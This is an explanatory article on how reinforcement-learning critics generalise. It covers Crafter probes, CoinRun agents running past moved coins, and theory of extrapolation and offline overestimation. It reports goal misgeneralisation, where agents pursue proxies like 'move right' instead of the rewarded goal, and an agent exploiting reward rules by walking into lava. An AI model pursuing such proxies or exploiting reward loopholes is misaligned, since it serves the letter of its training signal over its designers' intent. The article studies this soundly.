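The plant test is cleaner because it changes only one square, from a ripe plant to an unripe one. The value fell by 0.652 on average, less than the full reward of 1, which makes sense because an unripe plant may ripen later. But the high score is weak evidence that the critic has learned a rule. Ripe and unripe plants look different, so the critic could pass by simply associating a ripe plant's appearance with an imminent reward.

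The team also ran the tests on earlier checkpoints. The scores were noisy before the agent had ever collected the item being tested, and rose as it began to succeed. The agent's success rate for diamonds was 0.7% after 100 million steps and 14.9% after a billion.

### Water and food

The next experiments asked whether water is worth more to a thirsty agent. Let $h$ be the agent's health and $r$ its drink level. The value that visible water adds is

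$$\Delta(h, r) = \hat V(h, r, \text{water}) - \hat V(h, r, \text{no water})$$

Naderi and colleagues took states from five steps before the agent drank, set health to 2 or 9 and drink to 0 or 9, and either left the water in place or turned it to grass. To pass, $\Delta(2, 0)$ had to be positive and larger than the other three differences. The food test was the same, but with cows and the food level.

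These tests do check for a combination. A critic that added a fixed bonus for water would produce four equal differences and fail. The separate comparisons also show where the critic fell short:

| Comparison | Water | Food |
|---|---|---|
| The resource adds value when health and supply are both low | 94.46% | 99.49% |
| It adds more at low supply than at full supply, with health low | 98.47% | 99.82% |
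| It adds more at low health than at full health, with supply empty | 85.63% | 83.53% |

The critic almost always assigned water a higher value when the agent was thirsty. Health had a less consistent effect, which accounts for most of the failures. These may not be errors, because an agent with two health points may die soon even with water nearby, in which case the water is worth less to it.

### The inventory as a record of progress

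In a sample episode that Naderi and colleagues plotted, the value starts high, drops quickly as the agent collects achievements, and is close to zero by step 300. It rises again briefly when the agent finds a diamond at step 610. Each achievement gives reward only once, so less reward remains to predict as the episode goes on. Discounting lowers the value further. At step 300, even a certain reward at step 610 is multiplied by $0.99^{310}$, or about 0.04. An accurate critic would therefore also output values near zero for much of the episode.

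The critic has no memory and its input contains no list of achievements, but the inventory gives it an indication of progress. When the team started from an empty inventory and added wood, a wooden pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn, the value generally fell at each step.

The inventory-swap test checked this on a larger scale. It paired a state a fifth of the way through each of the 10,000 episodes with one four-fifths of the way through the same episode, and swapped their 12 inventory numbers. The later inventory lowered the value in both surroundings in 89.06% of pairs. In 100 pairs the two inventories were identical, so swapping them could not change the value. Excluding those pairs, the figure is 89.96%.

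Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, had already suspected that memoryless Crafter agents use the inventory as a "scratchpad". When they hid the inventory display, a memoryless agent's standard Crafter score fell from 10.3 to 6.9, while the score of an agent with memory fell less, from 10.4 to 7.7. Their experiment measured how well the agents played, and the swap test shows a similar dependence on the inventory in a value head.

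For some achievements, the inventory is more reliable than a heuristic, which is what Naderi and colleagues call it. The player keeps its tools, so an iron sword in the inventory means the reward for making one is gone. Twelve of the 22 achievements consist of collecting or making something with its own inventory entry. The other ten, such as eating a cow or defeating a zombie, leave no entry. An agent with an iron sword has probably done most of those too, but only because it usually does them before making the sword.

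Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this kind of problem policy confounding. An agent's own routine creates correlations that hold only while it keeps to the routine. In one of their experiments, a signal at the start of a maze showed which of two goals would give a reward. Trained agents took a different path for each signal, so they could choose the goal from their position alone and no longer needed to remember the signal. When Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that made the agents slide onto the other path, the agents often went to the wrong goal.

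PPO may offer some protection because it trains on advantages. Suau (2025) showed in *Breaking Habits* that this shrinks the updates from an agent's most habitual situations. If one situation and action make up 95% of the cases that a network treats as alike, their advantage includes a factor of 0.05. In three small environments, agents trained on advantages coped with departures from their usual paths, while agents trained on plain $Q$ values did not. However, the agents that slid on the ice were also trained with PPO, so the protection is incomplete.

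### Why most episodes ended in lava

In 69.0% of the recorded episodes, the agent walked into lava and died. This was more common after it had collected a diamond (78.0%) than in episodes without one (64.2%).

The reward rules make this a sensible choice. An agent that starves to death from full health can lose up to 0.9 in reward as its health points fall, whereas lava ends the episode without a penalty. Staying alive brings little reward once no achievements are left. The agent does earn reward for recovering health points, but it has to lose them first, and discounting makes the later gain smaller than the earlier loss. If the agent loses a point now and recovers it 20 steps later, the net reward is $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{20}$, or about −0.018.

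The states just before the agent entered the lava fit this account. In 99.2% of them, food, drink or energy was at 2 or below, so a loss of health was probably close. Health was still full in 57.2%. The critic's output was negative in 71.84%, which means it predicted more losses than gains. Some of the deaths where it was not negative may have been accidents.

The negative value led the agent into the lava through its effect on training, since a trained PPO agent doesn't use its value output to act. Suppose the value of a state is −0.05 and stepping into lava yields 0. The advantage of the step is then +0.05, so PPO makes the step more likely. With a penalty of 2 for dying, the advantage would be −1.95.

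Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with that penalty. It stopped walking into lava to end its episodes, and it became better at collecting diamonds and eating ripe plants, presumably because it lived long enough to attempt them. This is good evidence for the explanation, but the penalty applied to every kind of death, so it also encouraged the agent to survive in other ways. The penalty also wasn't the only difference between the runs, because the learning rate fell to zero over 10 billion steps in this one and over 100 billion in the original.

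### How new the altered states were

Naderi and colleagues found evidence that the critic's output depends on the right combinations of elements in the state. They conclude that the value function contains an implicit world model, meaning an internal model of how the environment works. Their results don't establish this, because a network can respond to those combinations without being able to predict what will happen next.

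Most of the altered states were also only mildly new. An agent in training often passes a diamond before it has an iron pickaxe, or comes across water when it isn't thirsty. The tests mainly show that the critic handles recombinations of familiar features, at least in favourable conditions. In the diamond, iron and plant states, the reward was always one action away, so the tests don't show how the critic values a diamond at the edge of the view or across a lake.

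Instead of relying on rankings, one could measure the critic's error directly by letting the agent play on from the altered state many times and comparing its average return with the critic's estimate. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an Amidar agent that chose its moves by estimating $Q$. They built a version of the game that let them create states no sequence of moves would reach, for example by removing enemies or filling in pieces of the track before play began. In ordinary play, the agent's value errors were small and centred on zero. In the altered states, it always overestimated. After some changes it mostly stood still and died without completing any piece of track, even though the change had brought it closer to finishing the level. An ordering test could miss an error like this, because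 a critic that overestimates every variant by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

None of the Crafter interventions introduced an unfamiliar kind of object. Stanić and colleagues came closer by changing the colours of trees, cows, stones and other common objects. An agent that had seen only the original colours scored 10.5 with them and 7.3 with the new ones. The score did not drop when each new colour had made up 16% of the objects in training. However, these scores measure the policy rather than the value head. The agents also learned from pictures, in which a recoloured cow keeps its shape.

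An agent that reads a list of numbers can't rely on such a resemblance when it meets a new kind of object. The list has a separate entry for each type of terrain on each square. If a type never appeared in training, its entries were always zero, so training could not have adjusted the weights attached to them. The critic's response to the new object would then depend on the random initial values of those weights.

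## How the value head and the policy generalise when the coin moves

Moving the coin in CoinRun separates it from the end wall, but both look just as they did in training. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used this change in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to find out what a trained agent was pursuing. In the 2022 version of the paper, they also tested the value head and found that it had learned something different from the policy.

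### Running past the coin

The team trained a PPO agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. They then ran it on new levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues something other than what training rewarded. Falling into the first chasm would have been an ordinary failure of skill. The training rewards fitted "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, and the team guesses that the agent learned to go right because that is such a simple rule for choosing actions. Their maze agent, trained with the cheese always in one corner, likewise went to that corner after they moved the cheese.

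An agent that only runs right will still collect many coins by chance, so its score needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in their paper *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 altered levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that switched at random between three ways of moving right. The agent's skill at avoiding enemies and chasms could explain the whole difference. In one level, the coin was in plain view behind the trained agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

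### What raised the value estimate

None of this shows what the value head had learned. The policy might have ignored the coin while the value head still gave higher outputs when a coin was near, as Hilton and colleagues' attributions on ordinary levels would suggest. Langosco and colleagues therefore took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the value head's output for each group. The average was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and a visible coin made no significant difference at any stage.

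This result is hard to judge when the coin is in the middle of a level. If the agent were certain to collect a coin 20 steps away, the value would be 0.98, compared with 0.90 for a coin 100 steps away. This agent often misses a coin in the middle, so even an accurate value head might respond only weakly to it. An average can also hide the effect of a coin that raises the value in some frames and lowers it in others.

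The end of the level is a clearer case. The value head gave its highest outputs there, whether or not a coin was in view. If there is no coin at the end wall and the agent never turns back, its future reward is zero, so the value head overestimated the reward its own policy would collect.

The team also made heat maps from the gradient of the value with respect to each pixel, and these highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The team acknowledged that the coin might still matter somewhat, and said they often could not explain why an effect was positive or negative. Comparing average values gives better evidence because it measures the output itself.

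### Through the wall

In ordinary levels, an agent that goes right looks the same as one that goes to the end wall, because the wall stops both. Langosco and colleagues told the two apart by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In the typical episode they plotted, the value peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, and was lower after that.

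If the policy had generalised the way the value head did, the agent would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. The team describes the policy as pursuing "move right" and the value head as favouring "move to the wall", neither of which is "move to the coin". They call the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The mismatch is possible because the value head affects a PPO agent's policy only during training, and only in states that the agent visits. Suppose the output is 0.95 just before the wall and 0.80 beyond it. The temporal-difference error for stepping through is then

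$$0.999 \times 0.80 - 0.95 \approx -0.15$$

while standing still costs only about 0.001 per step. Had training continued in these levels, the value head would at first have pushed the policy towards staying at the wall. In the original training, the wall was solid, so no such correction ever took place.

Forecasts of this agent's behaviour at the permeable wall based on the value head would have been wrong all 114 times. The value head learned which sights come before reward when this policy plays, while the policy learned which actions to take. The two are consistent in familiar levels because going right leads to the wall, and the wall has a coin beside it. A high value for a new object is therefore weak evidence that the agent will go to it. Similarly, a coin's lack of effect on the value head's output doesn't show that the policy ignores coins, which took a separate test to establish.

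"Keep going until the episode ends" fits what the policy did in the 114 cases as well as "move right" does, though "move right" is the simplest description.

### Attribution when the coin has moved

In 2021, before these measurements, the team had tried to answer the question using Hilton and colleagues' attribution tools and published agent. They first confirmed that this agent also ran past moved coins. The tools had shown the coin adding to the agent's value estimate on ordinary levels, but it generally no longer did so on altered levels.

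The team also repeated the factorisation that groups channels into features, using frames with moved coins. On ordinary levels, one feature had stood out as a coin detector. On the new frames, coins appeared among the top examples for several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team judged this inconclusive. They found it clearer to follow the value through a single episode. The value rose far more when the end wall came into view than whenever the coin did.

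Hilton replied that the published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the two speed squares, so the frames were new to the agent in two ways. Hilton also noted that the team had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to compute the attributions. A coin feature might still affect the value on those levels, but too weakly for the factorisation to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on the altered ones.

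Even a real drop in attribution could have two causes, because each attribution is the product of an activation $a$ and an averaged gradient $\bar g$. Suppose a coin at the end of a level gives $a = 1$ and $\bar g = 0.03$, so it adds 0.03 to the value. If a moved coin adds only 0.01, the earlier layers may be detecting it less strongly, which lowers $a$, or the later layers may be using that detection less, which lowers $\bar g$. Hilton expected a mixture of both. Recording $a$ by itself would distinguish the two causes.

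The later layers may respond poorly to a moved coin. Coins never appeared in the left half of the frame during training, and the fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, so training never adjusted the weights on the left for coins. Even if a convolutional layer detects a coin there, the value might not rise.

Some of the same researchers later turned to generated images, an approach that Chiswick, Braun and colleagues presented in a talk, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*. An unfinished draft, *Saliency as causality*, describes a model that researchers can tune to generate whole sequences of frames containing chosen events, such as a sharp fall in the agent's value. Such sequences could reveal what lowers the value besides the objects researchers think to move.

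### Why the value head and the policy learn different things

Predicting reward requires different information from choosing actions. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates this with two levels of Ninja, another Procgen game. Their opening frames show the same arrangement of objects against different backgrounds, and the correct move in both is to go right. But a PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount of 0.999 and a reward of 1, the opening frames are worth 0.976 and 0.951. The arrangement of objects doesn't reveal this difference, so a network can only predict it by recognising the level, for example from the background colour. An agent trained on 200 levels did output a higher value for the shorter level from the first frame.

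Raileanu and Fergus then trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents with more training levels scored better on new levels but predicted their returns less accurately. This correlation alone doesn't show that accurate values harm the policy, since memorising 10,000 levels is harder than memorising 200. In a more persuasive experiment, they gave the policy and the value function separate networks, and also trained the policy network to predict advantages. This agent averaged 162 on new levels across the 16 Procgen games, on a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100. When the policy network had to predict values instead of advantages, the agent did worse on new levels in the four games they compared.

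Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what each network learns when the two are separate. They used mutual information, which for two quantities $X$ and $Y$ is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is zero when knowing $X$ doesn't help you guess $Y$, and grows as the guess improves. Garcin and colleagues recorded activations from trained agents in Procgen and estimated how much information they carried about four things. The figures below are for PPO and give the change from a shared network to separate ones.

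| Information in the activations about | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the frame comes from | −20% | +35% |
| The return that followed | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive frames | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two frames are successive | −96% | +324% |

The policy network kept more of the information that distinguishes one action from another and dropped most of the information about which frame follows which. The value network did the opposite, and the training level was also easier to identify from its activations. The same difference appeared with two other training algorithms related to PPO.

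Garcin and colleagues explain the division with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent accepts good parts and rejects faulty ones. Choosing the right action requires knowing only whether the current part is faulty, while predicting the total reward under a perfect policy requires knowing only how many parts are left. A network that kept only the information needed for the value would therefore be useless for choosing actions. Because the number of parts left depends on the level, values carry more information about particular levels than actions do.

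The same reasoning fits the permeable wall. When the coin is always at the end, moving right while avoiding hazards works at any distance from the coin. But the value depends on how many steps are left, and the end wall strongly indicates that few are. This is an inference, since Garcin and colleagues did not study moved coins. Langosco and colleagues' agent also used one convolutional network for both heads, so the percentages in the table don't describe it directly.

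Nor does protection against memorising levels extend to a moved coin. Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between an agent's average return on its training levels and on new ones is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z;L)}$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $I(Z;L)$ is the information that the policy's activations carry about the level, and $D$ is twice the largest possible value. With values between 0 and 1 and 100,000 training levels, the gap can't exceed about 0.03, even if the activations identify every level perfectly. But the theorem assumes that the new levels come from the same generator. A generator that moves the coin is a different one, so the agent can meet this bound and still run past the coin.

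In the table, the policy network carried 37% more information about returns than a shared network, although it wasn't trained to predict them. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the frames the agent saw. The value head affects the advantages, which change the policy, and the changed policy visited states whose images contained more information about the return. The policy network extracted about the same fraction of that information as before. A value head can therefore influence which situations an agent trains on, even when it shares no weights with the policy.

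### How many moved coins it takes

The most direct remedy is to move the coin during training. Koch and colleagues trained additional agents with the coin at a random position in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels, and tested them all on levels with randomly placed coins. As the percentage went up, the agents reached the end without the coin less often. At 2%, they did so about a third as often as agents that had never seen a moved coin. But they died or got stuck more often.

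It is surprising that so little variety helped so much. Armstrong and colleagues' agent collected 59% of randomly placed coins without aiming for them. At that rate, an agent that ignores the coin would miss it in only 41% of the altered levels, or 0.8% of all its training levels.

Advantages may explain part of this. Suau had shown that they shrink the updates from an agent's habitual situations, and the same formula leaves updates from rare situations large. In Suau's example, an agent picks up a key at the start of a corridor and opens a door at the far end. Suppose its value estimate depends only on its location. With a policy that chooses the best action 90% of the time, the agent almost always has the key when it reaches the door. Stepping to the door with the key then has an advantage of 0.006, while doing so without the key has an advantage of −0.994. Training on $Q$ would use 1 and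 0 instead, so the many routine successes would dominate the updates and the rare failure would add nothing.

A level with a moved coin could work the same way. If the value head predicts a coin at the end wall and the agent finds none on 1 arrival in 100, that arrival has an advantage of about −0.99, while each of the others has +0.01. If the coin never moves in training, the agent has no such arrival to learn from.

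However, most PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, so a batch of routine successes produces updates as large as those from any other batch. Suau found that agents trained with this rescaling failed the key test, which may be why PPO agents in earlier work still formed habits. Larger batches partly made up for training on $Q$ in two of Suau's three environments, presumably because they were more likely to include rare cases. All three environments were small grid worlds, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex games.

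Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how rare informative levels can be before training fails. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a fraction $\alpha$ of the levels is informative, meaning that they separate the proxy from the real goal, and training stops once the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can meet this stopping condition. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore possible in such cases, though the argument doesn't show that it will happen.

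Their alternative uses regret, which is the difference between the best possible return on a level $\theta$ and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret on whatever mix of levels is worst for it. If an agent ignores the coin, an adversary can fill the mix with levels where doing so loses the full reward, however rare those levels were originally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of the same levels. Nobody has to know the proxy in advance, but the reward must be correct in the rare levels and the training program must be able to produce them.

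They tested this in three grid mazes, varying the share of informative levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in one maze and on a dish in another. In the third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and the informative levels had many keys and few chests. Ordinary training needed about 10% informative levels in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. The threshold evidently varies between games, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a safe rule for others.

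The regret-based methods store the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and train on those. In the corner maze, all of these methods worked when 1% of levels were informative. The most capable version also made small edits to stored levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It worked in all three mazes at every nonzero percentage tested.

In most games, one can't calculate the best possible return, so the practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved on a level. In the key maze, this made the editing method worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely did well on the informative levels by chance, so its shortfall there looked smaller than it was.

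If no levels separate the cheese from the corner, storing past levels can't help. Editing levels can help, but only if the edits can move the cheese away from the corner. The original CoinRun generator puts the coin at the end of every level, so an agent that runs right has no regret for these methods to detect.

Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent without telling it whether it had succeeded in altered levels. The agent first learned from ordinary levels, then explored 50 altered ones. Their algorithm used images from both to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person chose the coin function, and the agent practised on altered levels for 100,000 steps with that function as its reward. It then collected the coin in 71.70% of new altered levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two functions, with no human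 choice, collected it in 65.42%, and the standard agent collected it in 59.13%. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard for others to check how it found the right pair of candidates.

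## What determines the value of a state unlike any in training

Langosco and colleagues found that the critic in CoinRun was indifferent to the coin, but a critic that valued the coin would have fit the training rewards equally well. The arithmetic in the network's last layer is simple and helps explain why training can leave such a choice open.

### What the last layer can add

As before, the value is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, written here as $\varphi(s)$, plus a constant:

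$$V(s) = w \cdot \varphi(s) + b$$

Now put a new object into the state $s$ and call the result $s'$. The constant $b$ cancels, and the value changes by

$$V(s') - V(s) = w \cdot \big(\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)\big)$$

An object that leaves every feature unchanged adds nothing to the value, whether it would help or harm the agent. If it activates a feature learned in training, it adds that feature's weight times the activation. Suppose a coin feature has weight 0.02 and an activation of 1 for real coins, and a yellow gem activates it at 0.5. The gem then adds 0.01 to the value, although the agent has never received any reward from a gem. An unfamiliar object can also lower the value just by covering a coin.

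A feature that is never active during training, such as one for a type of terrain in Crafter that the agent never saw, keeps its random starting weight unless training also shrinks unused weights. An object that activates such a feature gets an arbitrary value.

Which features an object activates can also depend on what else is in the picture, because the earlier layers are nonlinear.

### Splitting credit between features that appear together

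Hilton and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a toy case. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of a level comes into view, and that a coin and a wall always appear there together. Any two weights that add up to 2% will fit:

| Weights for coin and wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1% | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| 3% and −1% | +2% | +3% | −1% |

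These two critics fit every training level equally well, but a wall without a coin raises one critic's value estimate and lowers the other's. Which critic training produces therefore depends on how it searches for weights, as well as on the data.

For fixed features, one can work out what gradient descent would choose. Let $a$ be the list of activations when the coin and wall are both in view, and let $y$ be the 2% they should add. Each step of training, with step size $\eta$, changes the weights by

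$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - w \cdot a)\,a$$

Every step adds a multiple of $a$. If the weights start at zero, they end up as a multiple of $a$ as well, and the only multiple that fits is

$$w = \frac{y}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\,a, \qquad w_i a_i = y\,\frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

Each feature's share of the credit is therefore proportional to its squared activation. With equal activations, the coin and wall get 1% each. If the coin feature has an activation of 1 and the wall feature 3, the weights are 0.2% and 0.6%. The coin then contributes 0.2% (0.2% × 1) and the wall 1.8% (0.6% × 3), nine times as much. A coin on its own would add only 0.2% because its feature is weaker, even though the coin brings the reward.

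This illustration has two features and one repeated training example, whereas CoinRun has many different frames. Even a few frames with a wall and no coin would move the two weights apart. The split also depends on the optimiser. Many PPO programs use Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately. In this example, Adam would give both features a weight of 0.5%, so the split would be 25% to 75%.

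The starting weights matter as well, since training never changes the part of $w$ that is perpendicular to the activations it has seen. Let $w_0$ be the starting weights. Split the features of a new state into a part $\varphi_\parallel$ that some combination of training states could produce and a perpendicular part $\varphi_\perp$. For fixed features and plain gradient descent,

$$V(s') = w \cdot \varphi_\parallel + w_0 \cdot \varphi_\perp + b$$

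If a coin and a wall each have an activation of 1 and random starting weights of 2% and −2%, their values cancel when both are in view. Training then adds 1% to each weight and stops at 3% and −1%. The features of the wall alone are half of "coin plus wall" and half of "wall minus coin". The first half contributes 1% after training, and the second contributes −2%, which comes entirely from the random starting weights. The wall alone is therefore worth −1%.

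### When the network learns its features too

In a real agent, training also changes the earlier layers that produce the features, and this can make the split much more uneven. Suppose the picture shows the coin with strength 1 and the wall with strength 3. Each feature now has two trainable numbers, one for how strongly the network detects the object and one for how much the detection counts towards the value. Let $p_i$ be the product of the two and $x_i$ the strength of the object in the picture. If both numbers start out small and equal, then in very small training steps

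$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = 2\,(y - p_1 x_1 - p_2 x_2)\,x_i\,p_i$$

Both products grow exponentially, but the wall's grows at three times the rate. If each starts at 0.001%, the coin's product has grown about 9-fold and the wall's about 660-fold by the time the total reaches 2%. The wall then has 99.6% of the credit, and no error is left to train on, so the coin feature stays weak. Researchers call this gradient starvation. A related term, simplicity bias, describes a network's tendency to rely on the simplest of several equally predictive features.

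These toy sums suggest how a value head might come to rely more on a large wall than on a small coin, but they don't show that this happened in CoinRun. They also leave out the way a value head's training targets change as its own estimates change.

For deeper networks, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) draws on earlier proofs about networks that learn to sort inputs into two classes by gradient descent in very small steps. When such networks are deep and wide enough, training tends to produce weights that pass on very few independent directions in each layer, in the extreme almost a single one. Whatever is new about an input may then be lost before it reaches the output.

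### Far from the training data

How a network's output changes as its input moves further from anything in training depends on how that distance is defined.

Most image networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network becomes linear far from its data. Choose a direction $v$ and move outwards from the origin to the point $tv$. As $t$ grows,

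$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h$$

so each further step of length $h$ changes the output by the same amount. The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction, and the error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained on squared error in infinitesimal steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the output became almost linear as soon as the input left the training range.

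Extrapolating a value function in a straight line is usually wrong. Suppose a network receives the distance to a coin as a number, and training included distances of up to 50 steps. With a discount of 0.99, the value at 50 steps is 0.605 and is falling by about 0.006 per step. If the network continued that line, its output would reach zero at about 150 steps and −0.9 at 300. The true value at 300 steps is 0.05, and it can never be negative in a game without penalties. But if an earlier layer had computed $0.99^{\text{distance}}$, a straight line in that feature would be correct at every distance. Xu and colleagues make the same point about networks that process graphs, which worked on larger graphs when the nonlinear part of the task was built into their structure or inputs.

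They also proved that linear extrapolation is correct when the true function is linear and there is enough training data, extending in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger if one input never varied in training, or if some inputs were always negative. They relate this to misleading correlations, such as a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. When some combinations of features are missing, the data don't cover every direction and the guarantee no longer applies. The same is true when a coin always stands beside a wall in training.

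A straight line can also grow without limit. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, showed that a common component prevents this. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the activations in a layer so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. In the infinitely wide limit, the output after training, averaged over random starting weights, is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs $x_i$:

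$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\, \Theta(x, x_i)$$

Here $\Theta$ is a measure of similarity that depends on the network's design, and the coefficients $c_i$ depend on the training data. Without layer normalisation, $\Theta$ grows with the size of $x$, and for some training sets $f$ has no upper limit. If at least one layer is normalised, $\Theta$ stays bounded, and so does $f$ for any finite training set.

The guarantee depends on the training process as well as the design. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that, even with layer normalisation, hand-chosen weights can fit the training data perfectly and still give unlimited outputs.

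Ziomek and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that predicted a structural property of proteins. They trained the networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation had an $R^2$ of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for those without it, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On small proteins, all the networks scored between 0.58 and 0.60. Ziomek and colleagues point out that a bounded output isn't necessarily correct, since sometimes the trend does continue beyond the training data.

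### Drifting towards the average

A picture can be unfamiliar even if none of its pixel values is extreme. Kang and colleagues studied this kind of novelty by training networks on eight image and text datasets, then testing them on inputs such as blurred photographs, sketches and reviews by different customers. The less the test inputs resembled the training data, the closer the outputs usually came to the best constant prediction, which is the single answer that would minimise the training error if the network ignored its input. For squared error, the usual loss for a value head, that constant is the average training target.

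The weights in the later layers respond mainly to the few directions that training inputs produced. Unfamiliar inputs match these directions less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the constants $b$ in each layer. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, those constants alone produced something close to the best constant prediction. The baseline in Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun attributions was of the same order as the average value, which fits this pattern.

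This drift wouldn't make a value head's estimates cautious. A good CoinRun agent reaches the coin from almost every frame, so its average value is high. If the drift occurs in its value head, a screen full of unfamiliar deadly objects would get a value close to that of an ordinary screen. The drift might also help explain why Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent overestimated the value of the altered states. If the head outputs roughly the usual value while the policy plays much worse than usual, the value is too high.

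Whether the drift leads to cautious choices depends on what the average is. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for naming each of ten classes of image, with 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for not answering. The average reward for naming any given class is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

so as the pictures became noisier and the predictions drifted towards these averages, the system declined to answer more often. A standard classifier trained on the same images almost never declined, because declining was never the right label.

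Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Images altered to fool a network pushed its outputs further from the constant, and their signal grew in the later layers. Another network estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring moved its estimates towards the average, but scattered specks of noise raised them. The team guesses that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, and that the unfamiliar noise activated this feature.

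These experiments involved networks that make one prediction at a time. Kang and colleagues leave open how the drift affects agents that learn from their own predictions over many steps.

### When maximisation selects the errors

Offline reinforcement learning is one setting in which values for unfamiliar choices tend to come out too high. The agent learns from a fixed record of earlier play and can't try anything itself. Many methods then train $Q$, the value of taking a given action first, towards the target

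$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The next state $s'$ is in the record, but the action $a'$ with the highest estimated value may not be. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) notes that the value estimates for such actions can be too low as well as too high. Taking the maximum over actions selects the overestimates.

Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0.5, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.65. That inflated number goes into the target for the step before, where taking the maximum inflates it again. If the same thing happened at every step with a discount of 0.99, the overestimate would grow to about 15.

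An agent that keeps playing can correct an overestimate by trying the overvalued action, getting a worse result than predicted, and lowering its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues tested what happens without that correction by training two agents at once on a simulated one-legged robot. Both used the same algorithm and the same data, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. A third agent learned from a million steps taken by an expert. It soon preferred actions the expert had not taken, and it failed to learn the task.

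Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how large the errors can get. They compared each method's average value estimate with the return its policy actually earned, again on the one-legged robot:

| Method | Data from one moderately good policy | Data from moderate and expert policies | Data from a mixture of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
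| Lowest of 2 estimates | +26 trillion | +3.7 million | +15 million |
| Lowest of 20 estimates | +885,000 | +24,050 | +2,470 |
| Policy kept close to the data | +4 | +66 | +1,399 |
| Penalty on chosen actions only | −157 | −151 | −23 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −7 | −43 | −11 |

Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates for actions the current policy favours and raises them for actions in the record. It minimises

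$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big]$$

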